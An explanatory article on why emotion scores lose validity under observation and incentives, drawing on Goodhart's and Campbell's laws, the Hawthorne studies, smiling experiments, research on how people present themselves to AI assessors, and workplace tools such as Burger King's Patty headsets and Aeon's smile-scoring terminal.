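# How emotion measures lose validity when people know they are measured

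## Background: felt emotion, displayed emotion and the score

Emotion measurement is the attempt to infer how people feel from what others can observe or record. Psychologists use questionnaires and film of faces, employers use recorded calls and staff surveys, and software firms use programs that label a face as happy or a message as frustrated. Nobody can observe another person's feelings directly, so these methods all depend on evidence that the person supplies, such as a smile, a tone of voice or an answer on a five-point scale. People who know that someone is collecting this evidence can alter it, and they have more reason to do so when money or reputation depends on the result. A measure that was informative in testing may then become much less informative.

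Suppose a call-centre worker's employer wants her to be warm with customers. A program analyses every recorded call and gives her a warmth score between 0 and 100. The employer hopes a high score means she feels friendly towards the callers. Several steps lie between her feelings and the score, and she can interfere with most of them.

### The chain from feeling to score

The worker's felt state is the emotion, mood or satisfaction she has, in this case how friendly she feels towards the person on the line. Her display is whatever she shows or says that others can read as emotion, whether involuntary or deliberate. An affect signal is anything observable that someone uses to infer a felt state, such as the pitch of her recorded voice. The affect score is the number or label that a person or program derives from those signals. When the measure works as intended, feeling friendly makes her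 voice warmer, the microphone records the change, and the program converts the recording into a score of 82.

Employers and researchers use six main kinds of signal.

| Signal | Example at the call centre | How the worker could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Face | A webcam records how often she smiles on video calls | Smile on purpose |
| Voice | Software measures the pitch and pace of her speech | Speak in a brighter tone |
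| Text | A program counts friendly words in her chat messages | Paste in friendly phrases |
| Physiology | A wristband records her heart rate | Breathe slowly |
| Self-report | A form asks how cheerful she felt today, from 1 to 5 | Tick a higher number |
| Ratings by others | Callers rate her from 1 to 5 after the call | Ask them for a 5 |

Heart rate can register a feeling that a worker never displays, so physiological measures can bypass displayed emotion. Ratings by others also depend on the rater. If a caller gives the worker a 5, the employer may treat it as evidence of her warmth or of the caller's satisfaction, and a caller who has just received a refund may give a 5 to a curt worker.

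The earliest thing she can change is the feeling itself. She might remind herself that an angry caller has had a bad week, and find that she feels some sympathy. Her score rightly goes up, because what she feels has changed. If she intervenes later in the chain, the score can change even though the feeling hasn't.

Most of the problem arises when people display their emotions. *Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) describes two systems of nerves that move the human face. One is involuntary and active when a person feels an emotion, and the other is under voluntary control. The evidence for two systems comes from patients with neurological damage. Some can pose a smile on request but do not smile when something pleasant happens to them, while others smile at pleasant events but cannot pose a smile. In healthy people the two systems work together, so a face rarely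 shows a feeling without any voluntary control. People practise this control every day by following display rules, which are social norms about who may show which emotions to whom. For example, an employee may smile to hide anger at the boss.

She can also tamper with what reaches the program without changing her display. She could move the microphone or pass difficult callers to a colleague. If her employer used the wristband, she could try a countermeasure, a deliberate act to change a physiological reading, such as the slow breathing in the table. She usually cannot alter the final step, from signal to score, but her supervisor can. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, give the parallel case of a teacher who alters grades. The pupils learn nothing extra, and the grades become a worse guide to what they know.

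### Validity

Validity is the degree to which differences in the felt state cause differences in the score. The causal part of this definition follows *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004), which calls a test valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it produce variations in the results. That definition is all or nothing, but a graded one suits emotion better because a warmth score can depend partly on how the worker feels and partly on her accent, a cold or the quality of the line.

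The definition requires a cause, not just a correlation, and the difference matters. Suppose the program marks down calls with background noise, and that noise also puts the worker in a bad mood. Her score and mood would then rise and fall together, although her mood did not affect the score. If she were miserable on a quiet day for some other reason, her score would not drop. For this reason Borsboom and colleagues want validation research to examine the processes by which an attribute affects the score, whereas the validity theory of their day concentrated on meaning and correlation. Many specialists in testing instead apply the term validity to how people interpret and use a score. That view has its merits, but the causal one makes it easier to see what goes wrong when people react to being measured, since one can ask at which step between feeling and score the feeling stopped having an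 effect.

A score's validity also depends on what it is used for. If a manager only wants callers to hear a friendly voice, the score doesn't need to track what staff feel, and a well-acted warm tone is a success. But the same tone causes an error if the company uses the score to find staff who are close to burning out.

Validity can be poor before anyone reacts to being scored, because the same expression can accompany different feelings. *More than just smiling*, a study of the facial behaviour that goes with 22 positive emotions, found no specific pattern for five of them, including admiration, and found the same smile with wrinkled eyes for tenderness and triumph. In *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences*, speakers reported far more anger in the condition designed to make them angry, but their faces showed no significant increase in anger, and they displayed about as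 much joy as in the condition designed to make them joyful. Dawel and colleagues conclude that the link between face and feeling is real but weak and variable. The most substantial contrary evidence is *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, which analysed 45,231 facial reactions to evocative videos and found that faces predicted at least 12 dimensions of what people reported feeling. These results are compatible, because a sample that large can reveal a link too weak for anyone to infer one worker's mood from one call.

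### How use corrupts a measure

The best-known statement of the idea that using a measure can spoil it comes from Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England. He was speaking about monetary policy at a conference in Sydney in 1975. In the early 1970s, central banks had begun trying to control inflation by targeting the quantity of money. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart’s law* (2018) that each country tended to pick the measure of money that had so far shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property crash could explain some of that, but the worst breakdowns tended to be in the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart's Law was that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

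Goodhart has since described this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. Chance could also explain what he observed. The banks had selected the measures with the best records, and the best record in any group usually owes something to luck, so some decline was likely even if no bank or borrower had changed its behaviour. Goodhart instead attributes the decline to the behaviour of both sides. The people under control have an incentive to meet the target, and the authorities have an incentive to show that it has been met, which may lead them to overlook manipulation that they notice. The call-centre supervisor whose own bonus depends on the team's warmth is in much the same position as those authorities.

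Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, reached a similar conclusion from different material, and Manheim and Garrabrant note that he arguably reached it first. Campbell's law is that the more governments use an indicator, such as crime rates or test results, to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to distort the activity it was meant to track. In Texarkana, for example, teaching contractors who were paid according to their pupils' gains on a test taught the answers to items on it. Campbell thought that achievement tests could be good indicators of learning under ordinary teaching, but that they lost this value once the scores became the purpose of the lessons.

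The second half of Campbell's law, that using a measure to make decisions tends to distort the process it monitors, has no counterpart in Goodhart's sentence. A call-center worker scored on warmth may focus on sounding warm and have less attention left for the caller's problem. The employer then gets worse service as well as a worse measure.

The version that most people now quote came later. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about the auditing of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern drew on the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin for the wording "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This is easier to remember than Goodhart's wording, but it is also a much stronger claim. Goodhart said that regularities tend to collapse under pressure, so some may hold up, or weaken but remain useful. Only evidence can show whether an emotion score keeps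 any validity under pressure.

Manheim and Garrabrant say a Goodhart effect occurs when someone optimises a proxy and its statistical relationship with the goal collapses, and they distinguish four types. For emotion, this means that the link between a score and the felt state weakens once people select on the score or reward it.

### Awareness and incentive

Writers often confuse Goodhart's law with the idea that observing people changes them. McIntyre (2000), a Cambridge mathematician, compares the law to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, explaining that "Measuring a system usually disturbs it". But central banks had been measuring the money supply before they made it a target. According to Goodhart, the damage came when they used the numbers for control.

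The example of the call-centre worker can separate the two causes. Suppose first that a university researcher records her calls for a month and credibly promises that her employer will never see the results, and nothing depends on her score. Awareness of the recording alone may still make her sit up straighter and speak more brightly, or it may make her self-conscious and stiff, so it is hard to predict even whether her score will rise or fall. Psychologists use the term "reactivity" for any change in behaviour, feeling or report caused by measurement. When the change comes from knowing about the observation, it is often called the Hawthorne effect, after studies at an American factory.

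Now suppose that the employer takes over the program and pays a bonus for scores above 80. The worker now has stakes, meaning something to gain or lose by the score, and a reason to raise it. She will probably turn to strategic display, which is emotion shown for its effect on whoever reads or scores it. *The Perverse and the Reverse*, a Gresham College lecture on badly chosen targets, describes a similar case with a simpler measure. A financial company set its helpline staff a number of minutes per query and linked bonuses to it, and the staff soon learned to hit the number fairly accurately.

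How far she goes depends on how hard it is for her. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a statistician who builds a scoring formula on honest data and then makes it public. The people being scored then inflate a feature until inflating it further would cost them more than it earns. In the simplest case, inflating a feature by an amount a costs ca²/2, where c is how hard the feature is to fake. If the formula gives the feature a weight of β, each person inflates it by β/c, and the score rises by β²/c.

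How much faking harms validity depends on whether people differ in their ability to fake. Suppose two workers have unforced warmth of 6 and 5, and a formula multiplies warmth by 2. Their honest scores are 12 and 10. If c is 4 for both, each gains one point by faking, and the scores become 13 and 11. Both are too high, but the gap between them still reflects the difference in feeling. An employer who knows c can subtract the extra point, which is essentially the correction that Hennessy and Goodhart derive, although the workers still make an effort that gains them nothing. If instead the second worker is a natural actor, with a c of 1, she gains four points and scores 14, more than her warmer colleague. The score now depends partly on acting ability. The employer may be unable to correct for such differences; Hennessy and Goodhart cite a related model by Frankel and Kartik in which differences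 between people make it impossible to remove the bias.

The same reasoning applies to awareness of being measured. If the researcher's microphone made all workers act a little more cheerful, by the same amount, comparisons between them would still be valid. But if it made confident people more cheerful and shy people stiffer, the score would partly measure shyness.

The two causes are easy to confuse because the second normally comes with the first. A bonus can only motivate a worker who believes someone is scoring her. Comparing a month with no scoring to a month with scoring and a bonus therefore mixes the two effects. A month in between, when she knows about the scoring but it has no consequences for her, would separate them.

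Even then, the line between knowing you are watched and having something to lose is not perfectly sharp. Campbell discussed an experiment in New Jersey that guaranteed poor families an income. The families did not work less as a result, but critics suspected that they had stayed industrious because they knew the public was watching; some had given television interviews. The payments did not reward hard work, so this looks like an effect of awareness. But families who want to appear respectable on television also have something to lose, and so, to a lesser degree, does a call-centre worker who wants the researcher to think well of her.

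## What people change when they know they are observed

The Hawthorne effect takes its name from the Hawthorne Works, a factory near Chicago where the Western Electric Company employed about 35,000 people to make telephone equipment. In 1924 the company and a committee of the National Research Council began testing whether better lighting made workers more productive. They chose three departments in which women assembled relays and wound coils of wire. Until the spring of 1927, engineers changed the artificial light from time to time, always on a Monday. They told the women about each change and recorded how many pieces the women finished. The brightest setting was nine times as bright as the original. In the last phase the engineers moved one group to a room with blacked-out windows and dimmed the lamps step by step until, for one day, they gave about a third of their starting light.

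According to the textbook account, output rose after every change in lighting, including those that made the room darker. A second series of experiments at the plant, on rest breaks and working hours, seemed to confirm this, and the usual explanation was that the women worked harder because someone was studying them. For decades nobody could check the lighting results because researchers believed the records no longer existed. Levitt and List found the records in archives in Milwaukee and Boston and analysed them in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* (2009).

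Output jumped on Mondays whether or not the engineers had changed the lights, because the women always produced very little on Saturdays. The drop in output when the experiments paused for the summer is weak evidence of a Hawthorne effect, because output also fell in the two rooms that had already left the study. Output was 3 to 4 per cent higher during the experiments than before them, but this difference disappeared once Levitt and List allowed for differences between months. The best remaining evidence that the women reacted to being studied is that output rose slightly with artificial light, which they knew the engineers controlled, but not with daylight. A typical change in the lamps altered output by less than 1 per cent. Levitt and List call the famous pattern fictional and the evidence for any subtler effect weak.

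The Hawthorne effect could still be real elsewhere. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) gathered 19 studies designed to measure it, nearly all of them in health care. Some compared people who had filled in a questionnaire with people who had not, and others compared staff who knew they were being watched with staff who did not. Twelve of the 19 found a statistically significant effect. Across the 14 studies with yes-or-no outcomes, the pooled odds ratio was 1.17 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.06 to 1.30). At that ratio, if half of people would do something when nobody was studying them, about 54 per cent would do it as participants in a study. The five randomised trials in that pool gave a smaller odds ratio, 1.06, with a confidence interval that included 1, the value for no effect.

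The results varied so much that the average is not very informative. Staff in intensive care units used antiseptic hand rub on 29 per cent of the occasions that called for it when a nurse observed them covertly, and on 45 per cent after the researchers had announced the observation. But obstetricians who knew about a study of their accuracy estimated babies' weights no better than before, and academic reviewers who knew they were in a trial wrote no better reviews. One plausible reason is that people can clean their hands more often by deciding to, but trying to be accurate does little to improve an estimate of a baby's weight. This doesn't explain every result, since mothers in a breast-feeding study breast-fed for no longer than mothers outside it. McCambridge and colleagues conclude that there is "no single Hawthorne effect" and want researchers to stop using the term without further explanation.

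A later review, *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues, 2022), supports the same conclusion. It pooled 15 newer studies and found an odds ratio of 1.41. The ratio was only 1.04 in the eight stronger studies, which is compatible with no effect, and 1.79 in the seven weaker ones, so poor design probably accounts for much of the pooled effect. The review also defines the effect very broadly, including selection bias. People who agree to join a study tend to differ from people who refuse, and they would differ even if nobody reacted to being studied.

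Knowing that they are observed seems to change some of people's behaviour a good deal and some of it not at all, and there seems to be no standard Hawthorne effect that a researcher could subtract from a score. These reviews also contain little direct evidence about emotion. McCambridge and colleagues excluded studies with emotional outcomes, though they noted that the effects there might be larger.

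### Why people react

Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms, which affect different steps between feeling and score. The simplest is attention to oneself, since a question or a camera can make people think about something they would otherwise have ignored. In one trial in McCambridge and colleagues' review, 11 of 123 men who completed an online questionnaire about prostate testing later had the test, compared with 2 of 126 who did not complete it. The numbers are small, but the men may not have considered the test until someone asked. Similarly, a call-centre worker who knows she is being recorded may notice for the first time how irritated she sounds. This attention can change what people feel as well as what they show. Mood diaries, which a later section covers, are the clearest example.

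People may also guess what the observer wants and act accordingly. Psychologists call the cues that allow such guesses demand characteristics, and experimenters often invent a cover story to hide them. If participants work out that the researcher expects a funny film to cheer them up, they may smile more or report more happiness to be helpful. If they guess wrong, their behaviour will shift in a direction the researcher did not want.

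People who want approval can change their behaviour without guessing what a study is measuring. McCambridge and colleagues describe a study of ten paediatricians who had agreed to let researchers record their consultations. The doctors believed that the subject was communication with patients, but the researchers were counting how often they prescribed antibiotics for viral illnesses, against which antibiotics do not work. The doctors prescribed them in 46 per cent of the unrecorded cases and 17 per cent of the recorded ones. The size of that difference is doubtful, because the study had only ten doctors and used different methods to collect the data. But the change in behaviour makes sense, since any medical observer would disapprove of a useless prescription, whatever the study was about. The call-centre worker likewise knows from display rules what generally makes a good impression.

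Fear of evaluation is the expectation of being judged badly, and it may lead people to hide things more than to show them off. Earlier research, summarised in *Impact of social context on human facial and gestural emotion expressions*, found that people who described bad experiences to a stranger showed less negative emotion than people who described them alone, while those who described good experiences showed more positive emotion with a stranger. The paper's own study paired participants with friends, relatives or partners instead, and found no such difference between positive and negative emotion. One possible explanation is that people control their expressions mainly around those who are still forming an opinion of them, but politeness towards strangers would explain the results equally well.

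These mechanisms are hard to tell apart. McCambridge and colleagues note that the studies they reviewed were designed to test whether an effect existed, not how it came about. Some effects of having others nearby may not require thinking about being observed. Even cockroaches behave differently near other cockroaches, and *Social signalling as a framework for second-person neuroscience* reports a common explanation, that the presence of others raises arousal. In humans, believing that someone is watching has a further effect. The review *Audience effects* reports that telling participants an unseen person is watching over a video link is enough to produce it. The same review identifies a problem for nearly all this research, because participants in the "unobserved" group usually know that an experimenter will examine their data later.

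### Smiling for company

Bowling alleys make it possible to separate the effects of pleasure and company on smiling, because bowlers have their backs to their friends when the ball hits the pins and turn round a moment later. Kraut and Johnston (1979), in *Social and emotional messages of smiling*, observed 1,793 balls and found that bowlers often smiled when looking at or talking to other people, but not necessarily after a strike or spare. They then watched bowlers' faces over another 166 balls. *The Psychology of Smiling*, a popular account of the research, reports that after strikes and spares, 4 per cent of bowlers smiled while still facing the pins and 42 per cent smiled after turning round. Kraut and Johnston also observed 3,726 faces at a hockey game and 663 pedestrians. Kraut writes in *Why Bowlers Smile* that other researchers have replicated the work several times.

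The bowlers were not reacting to a measurement, and nobody asked them how they felt. A smile may also take a second or two to develop, so some of them might have been smiling by the time they turned round even in an empty building. *Sociality of Solitary Smiling* (Fridlund, 1991) deals with the timing problem by showing everyone the same pleasant material and changing only the company.

Fridlund showed 64 students a 13-minute videotape of babies, a dog, sea otters and a comedy sketch. Electrodes on their cheeks recorded activity in the muscle that pulls up the corners of the mouth. He told the students that the electrodes picked up brain waves and that their conscious behaviour didn't matter, so they had little reason to perform for him. A quarter of them came alone. The others each brought a friend, who either sat beside them or left the room. When the friend left, Fridlund falsely told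 the student that the friend was taking a psychological test or watching the same tape down the hall.

| Situation | Smile-muscle activity (logarithmic scale, mean of both cheeks) | Reported happiness (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Came and watched alone | 1.26 | 58.1 |
| Alone, friend believed to be taking a test | 1.30 | 60.8 |
| Alone, friend believed to be watching the same tape | 1.44 | 53.6 |
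| Sitting beside the friend | 1.45 | 65.4 |

Students who believed that a friend was watching the same tape elsewhere smiled as much as those who had the friend beside them. Their muscle activity was about 50% higher than that of students who had come alone. Reported happiness did not differ significantly between the groups, and happier individuals did not smile noticeably more. When Fridlund described the experiment to 24 undergraduates and five graduate students who specialised in faces and emotion, both groups predicted that happiness would rise along with smiling.

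With 16 students in each group and a single happiness rating at the end, Fridlund could easily have missed a modest difference in feeling. But such a difference could explain the smiles only if the happier groups smiled more, and the students who thought a friend was watching elsewhere gave the lowest happiness ratings of all. The result shows that smiling can vary for reasons unrelated to happiness, even when someone is alone in a room. Faces can still carry information about feelings, and much larger samples do find a link.

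The friend down the hall could not have seen the smiles, so the students were not trying to impress anyone. Fridlund argues that people respond to company they imagine. An earlier experiment, reported in *Audience effects on solitary faces during imagery* (Fridlund, Sabini and colleagues, 1990), supports him. People smiled more when they imagined enjoying themselves with others than when they imagined doing so alone. One can accept these results without accepting the broader theory that facial displays are tools for influencing other people and not expressions of emotion. That theory remains controversial, as Young (2018) notes in *A radical new theory proposes that facial expressions are not emotional displays*.

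An audience can make people look less pleasant. Adults make stronger faces at unpleasant smells when they have company, according to research cited in *Putting the Social in Emotions*. In *The effect of being watched on facial EMG and autonomic activity*, Hietanen, Kylliäinen and Peltola (2019) had 44 people look at a live model who either smiled or kept a neutral face. In one condition, participants believed that the model could not see them. When they thought the model could see them, the activity of their smile muscles differed more between the two faces. They did not smile more at the smiling model, but they seem to have smiled less at the neutral one. A company that puts a camera in front of its staff might therefore not see a uniform increase in smiling.

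### What people think a machine wants

Most people know much less about what a program is looking for than about what a human audience expects. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) report 12 studies with 13,342 participants. They found that people present themselves as more analytical, and less emotional and intuitive, when they think an AI will judge them. The researchers call this the AI assessment effect.

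In one experiment, 513 people imagined applying to a college. Half read that an AI would assess how they approached a task, and half read that a person would. Both groups then rated statements such as "I would figure things out logically" and "I would go by what felt good to me" on seven-point scales. Those who expected an AI gave higher ratings to the analytical statements (an average of 6.00, compared with 5.59) and lower ratings to the intuitive ones (4.20, compared with 4.82). These differences are moderate, and the effect was somewhat smaller in a representative American sample. In a less controlled test with 278 applicants for an event-planning job on the freelancing site Upwork, those who saw an advertisement mentioning an AI assessor also described themselves as more analytical, on average.

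To test which of the two groups described themselves more accurately, another study added people who were not told about any assessment. They rated themselves 5.42 on average on the analytical scale, compared with 5.60 for people facing a human assessor and 5.85 for people facing an AI. If the people who were not told about an assessment were roughly accurate, the other two groups both exaggerated how analytical they were, and those facing the AI did so more than twice as much.

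These were only ratings, which people could inflate freely, so Goergen and colleagues also ran a version in which participants had something to gain. About 1,800 people competed for places in a paid-research pool by ranking eight attributes, four of them analytical, by how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if they all come first and 18 for an even mix. The median total was 18 for people who expected a human judge and 16 for those who expected an algorithm. The shift is small, but participants had to rank intuitive qualities lower in order to rank analytical ones higher.

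People appear to adjust their answers because of what they believe about AI. Participants thought that an AI would put much more weight on analytical qualities than a human would, and those who believed this most strongly adjusted their answers most. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) likewise found that people see AI as driven by reason and humans as driven by emotion. To test whether the belief caused the adjustment, Goergen and colleagues tried changing it. They asked some participants to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong, and these people then ranked the attributes much as people with a human judge did. In a further experiment, they told participants that it was a misjudgement to think that algorithms cannot process emotion and intuition, and asked for a reason why an algorithm might focus on them. The effect reversed, and these participants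 presented themselves as less analytical than people facing a human did.

The second instruction was heavy-handed, and some participants probably took it as a hint about how to win. That does little harm to the argument, because such a hint changes what people believe about the scorer. Different descriptions of the same assessor shifted people's self-descriptions in opposite directions. A milder version of this effect occurs when companies say that an AI will handle the early stages but a human will make the final decision. In that condition, people's rankings fell between those for an AI alone and those for a human alone.

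Goergen and colleagues also estimated the effect on who gets chosen. They assumed that an employer would accept anyone with an analytical score above 6, and calculated that 27 per cent of participants would pass if an AI assessed them but not if a human did. This figure comes from self-ratings and an arbitrary cut-off, not from real hiring. Some people would also cross the cut-off with the same assessor, because people's answers to the same questions vary slightly from day to day. Still, the estimate shows that a shift of half a point or less on a seven-point scale can greatly affect who is chosen when many people score close to the cut-off.

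Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, studied people's work instead of their self-descriptions. They paid 208 people to write captions for 20 photographs and told them to be interesting, effortful and accurate. Each caption that ranked in the top 30 per cent for its picture earned a dollar. Each writer knew whether ChatGPT or a human graduate would judge their captions, but did not know that other writers had a different kind of judge.

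Captions written for ChatGPT were longer than those written for a human (251 characters against 229) but took less time to write (85 seconds against 94). Writers also pasted in text for 20.1 per cent of the captions for ChatGPT, compared with 10.4 per cent of those for a human, which suggests that they got help from another program more often when writing for ChatGPT. ChatGPT and human graders then graded every caption. Among captions of the same length, both gave higher grades to those written for a human.

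The most relevant result here is that people wrote shorter captions for human judges than for ChatGPT. Almog and colleagues suspect that writers assumed humans like concise writing, but the experiment did not ask writers what they thought each judge preferred. If they did assume this, they were mistaken, since an extra 100 characters raised the human graders' marks by about one point out of nine, twice as much as it raised ChatGPT's. Part of the effect may instead come from a wish for approval, because people with a human judge said that a high score would make them happier, even apart from the money.

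Neither set of experiments recorded faces or voices, so they apply to emotion measurement only by analogy. But they suggest that how people distort an emotion score depends on what they think the scorer rewards, as well as on whether they know about the score. Someone who believes that an AI rewards rationality might keep a straight face, while someone who has heard that the program counts smiles would probably smile. Goergen and colleagues cite research by Suen and Hung on job interviews in which some AI interfaces increased faking and others decreased it.

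Comparisons between people could still be valid if everyone held the same theory and acted on it to the same degree, but the evidence is against that. Goergen and colleagues found a stronger effect among younger people. The effect also appeared stronger among those who feared a bad evaluation, though that result was not statistically significant. Suppose two workers at the call centre feel equally friendly towards callers, but one thinks the warmth program rewards enthusiasm and the other thinks it rewards calm professionalism. If the first gets 85 and the second gets 70, the 15-point difference reflects what each has heard about the software. Their employer could remove this difference by explaining how the program works, and laws such as the European Union's AI Act push organisations towards such disclosure, but both workers would then also know what to imitate.

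## Four ways an emotion score separates from emotion

An emotion score can mislead an employer even if no worker tries to influence it. Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart effects into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They call whoever uses the measure the regulator, the regulator's goal G, and the measure M. At the call centre, the employer is the regulator, G is how friendly a worker feels, and M is her warmth score. Only adversarial effects require the workers to know about the scoring. The types often occur together, and one call centre could have all four.

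### Regressional: high scorers are partly lucky

An employer who picks the workers with the highest scores on an imperfect measure of friendliness selects partly for friendliness and partly for errors in the workers' favour. This is regressional Goodhart, modelled as M = G + noise, where M is the score and G is friendliness.

Suppose that warmth and noise are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum, the score, then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The top 1 per cent of any normal distribution averages about 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the top 1 per cent of workers have an average score of about 3.77. Warmth and noise vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of a high score. Even though nobody has cheated, the average warmth of these workers is only 1.88.

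| Workers chosen by score | Average score | Average warmth | Correlation of score and warmth among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top half | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 0.30 |
| Top one in a million | 7.00 | 3.50 | 0.19 |

Selecting by score still helps, since the chosen workers are much warmer than average. But an employer who could see feelings directly would choose a top 1 per cent with an average warmth of 2.67. The score also ranks the chosen workers poorly against each other, because their scores are close together and much of the difference is noise.

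If the program scores the same workers again next month, with new noise, their average will drop from 3.77 to 1.88. A manager who had praised them might wrongly conclude that praise makes people complacent. Averaging scores over several months reduces the problem. If the noise is independent each month, the top 1 per cent by four-month average would have an average warmth of 2.38. But averaging does not remove errors that recur every month, such as a bias in favour of one accent. Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect the most fundamental of the four because it affects every inexact measure.

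### Extremal: the old relationship fails at high values

A firm that sells a smile score has to learn from examples how smiles relate to feelings. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting high scores leads to cases unlike those examples, where the relationship is different. Suppose the firm records ordinary conversations in shops, where smile intensity ranges from 0 to 40 on a 100-point scale. It asks the staff how cheerful they felt and finds that cheerfulness is about 0.8 times smile intensity. A retailer then uses this formula to find its most cheerful employees and picks people whose smiles measure nearly 100, far above the range the firm recorded.

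The formula may be too simple, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. Suppose cheerfulness is really s − s²/200, where s is the intensity of the smile. For smiles up to 40, the firm's straight line is off by at most 2 points, so the firm has little reason to doubt it. For a smile of 100, the line predicts a cheerfulness of 80 when the true value is 50.

Alternatively, the relationship may change at some point, which they call a change in regime. In their model, G = M + x up to a certain value of M and G = M + y above it. Their example is wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than the gauges were built for. Similarly, broader smiles might go with greater pleasure up to an intensity that people rarely reach without trying, and nearly every smile above that intensity might be posed.

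More recordings of ordinary conversations could reveal a slight curve and so improve an overly simple formula, but not a change that begins beyond the range of the recordings. The retailer could cause either problem by searching old security footage for the broadest smiles, without any employee knowing.

### Causal: the employer changes the score directly

So far the employer has only chosen among people. Causal Goodhart occurs when the regulator intervenes in the process that produces the score and thereby weakens its link to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places where this can happen.

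The employer may change something that causes both the feeling and the score. Long queues of callers might make workers both irritable and curt. If the employer hires enough staff to eliminate the queues, moods and scores both improve, which is a real gain. But if queues were the main reason scores and moods varied together, the score is now a worse guide to who is unhappy. The employer may also intervene between the feeling and the score, for instance by installing software that brightens every voice before the program analyses it. Finally, it may set the score directly, by changing the numbers or by ordering staff to do exactly what the program counts.

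Some companies already count courtesy this way. In early 2026 Burger King was testing headsets with an AI assistant called Patty in 500 American restaurants (Durbin, 2026, *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*). Among other things, Patty can track how often employees say words such as "welcome", "please" and "thank you", and share the results with managers. The company asked franchisees and customers how to define friendliness, and managers can ask Patty how their restaurant is scoring (HCAMag, *Burger King tracks employee friendliness in new AI pilot*). The company is also working on ways to capture the tone of conversations.

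Burger King describes Patty as a coaching tool and told the Associated Press that the feature is "not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts". It said the words are one of many signals that help managers understand service. A company video mentions "friendliness scores", but Kaye reports in *Burger King rolls out AI headsets that track employee 'friendliness'* that the system compiles these by location.

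A cheerful worker who speaks freely probably says "thank you" more often than a sullen one, so the count may contain a little information about feelings. That information would disappear if a manager ordered everyone to say all three phrases to every customer. None of these reports describes such an order, but it would be the easiest way for a manager to raise a restaurant's score. Losing that information would matter only if the company used the score to judge how staff feel.

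In July 2024, the Japanese supermarket operator Aeon Retail introduced a terminal called Smile-kun, or "Mr Smile", in about 240 stores to train employees' smiles and voices, according to the Japanese trade site IoTBiz's article *【イオン】笑顔・発声トレーニングAI端末「スマイルくん」を導入し、従業員のスキルアップを実現*. Employees greet the terminal, which analyses more than 450 points on the face and scores the smile on a 100-point scale. It also gives feedback on the volume, clarity and pitch of the voice. Aeon complained that employees had different standards, and that some did not raise the corners of their mouths far enough or speak loudly enough.

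The company first tried the terminal in eight stores with about 3,400 staff. Mystery shoppers, who pose as customers, visited over three months, and Aeon says the rate of smiling and greeting rose to about 1.6 times its earlier level. Mystery shoppers are a better check than the terminal's own scores, since employees could learn to score well on the terminal and then ignore customers. But the article mentions no comparison stores, so some of the increase may have occurred because employees knew about the trial.

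The trial measured what staff did, but news reports presented the results as a measure of their attitude. The Express Tribune's *Japanese supermarket uses AI to measure employee smiles* reports that "service attitude" improved by up to 1.6 times. Lu, in the *South China Morning Post*, repeats the claim that the system can accurately rate a shop assistant's attitude. More frequent smiles are weak evidence of a better attitude when the employer has just trained everyone to smile. Aeon also wants to standardise smiles, and the better it succeeds, the less anyone can learn about an employee's mood from her smile.

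### Adversarial: the measured person has other aims

In adversarial Goodhart, someone other than the regulator weakens the link between score and goal while pursuing their own aims. At the call centre, this person is usually the worker. Manheim and Garrabrant divide these cases by whether the regulator has tried to change what that person wants.

In a Campbell-type case, the worker already has an aim, learns how the employer will use the score, and takes advantage of it. Suppose workers learn that the call centre plans to move its warmest staff to a new sales team. Some want to move because sales staff earn commission, so they start choosing easy calls, on which almost anyone sounds warm. The employer's measure is M = G + X, where G is the worker's warmth and X is the ease of the calls. Eagerness for commission was originally unrelated to X, but the two now tend to go together among the workers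 the employer selects. As a result, the team meant for warm workers includes too many who were selected because they wanted commission and chose easy calls.

In a cobra-type case, the regulator offers an incentive. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred the snakes to collect the reward. A bonus for warmth scores above 80 is a similar incentive, and it changes the worker's goal from G₀ to G₀ + M. She then looks for anything that raises M, including influences the employer had ignored because they never used to vary, such as her distance from the microphone. She could also raise her score by choosing easy calls, which Manheim and Garrabrant would class as a non-causal cobra effect because she only selects among calls and does not change how a call produces a score.

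An order and a bonus can therefore produce the same smile through different types of Goodhart effect. These types overlap, because an order normally comes with a penalty for disobeying it. Aeon also combines training with incentives by tracking each employee's progress and giving praise and awards to those who reach the highest levels.

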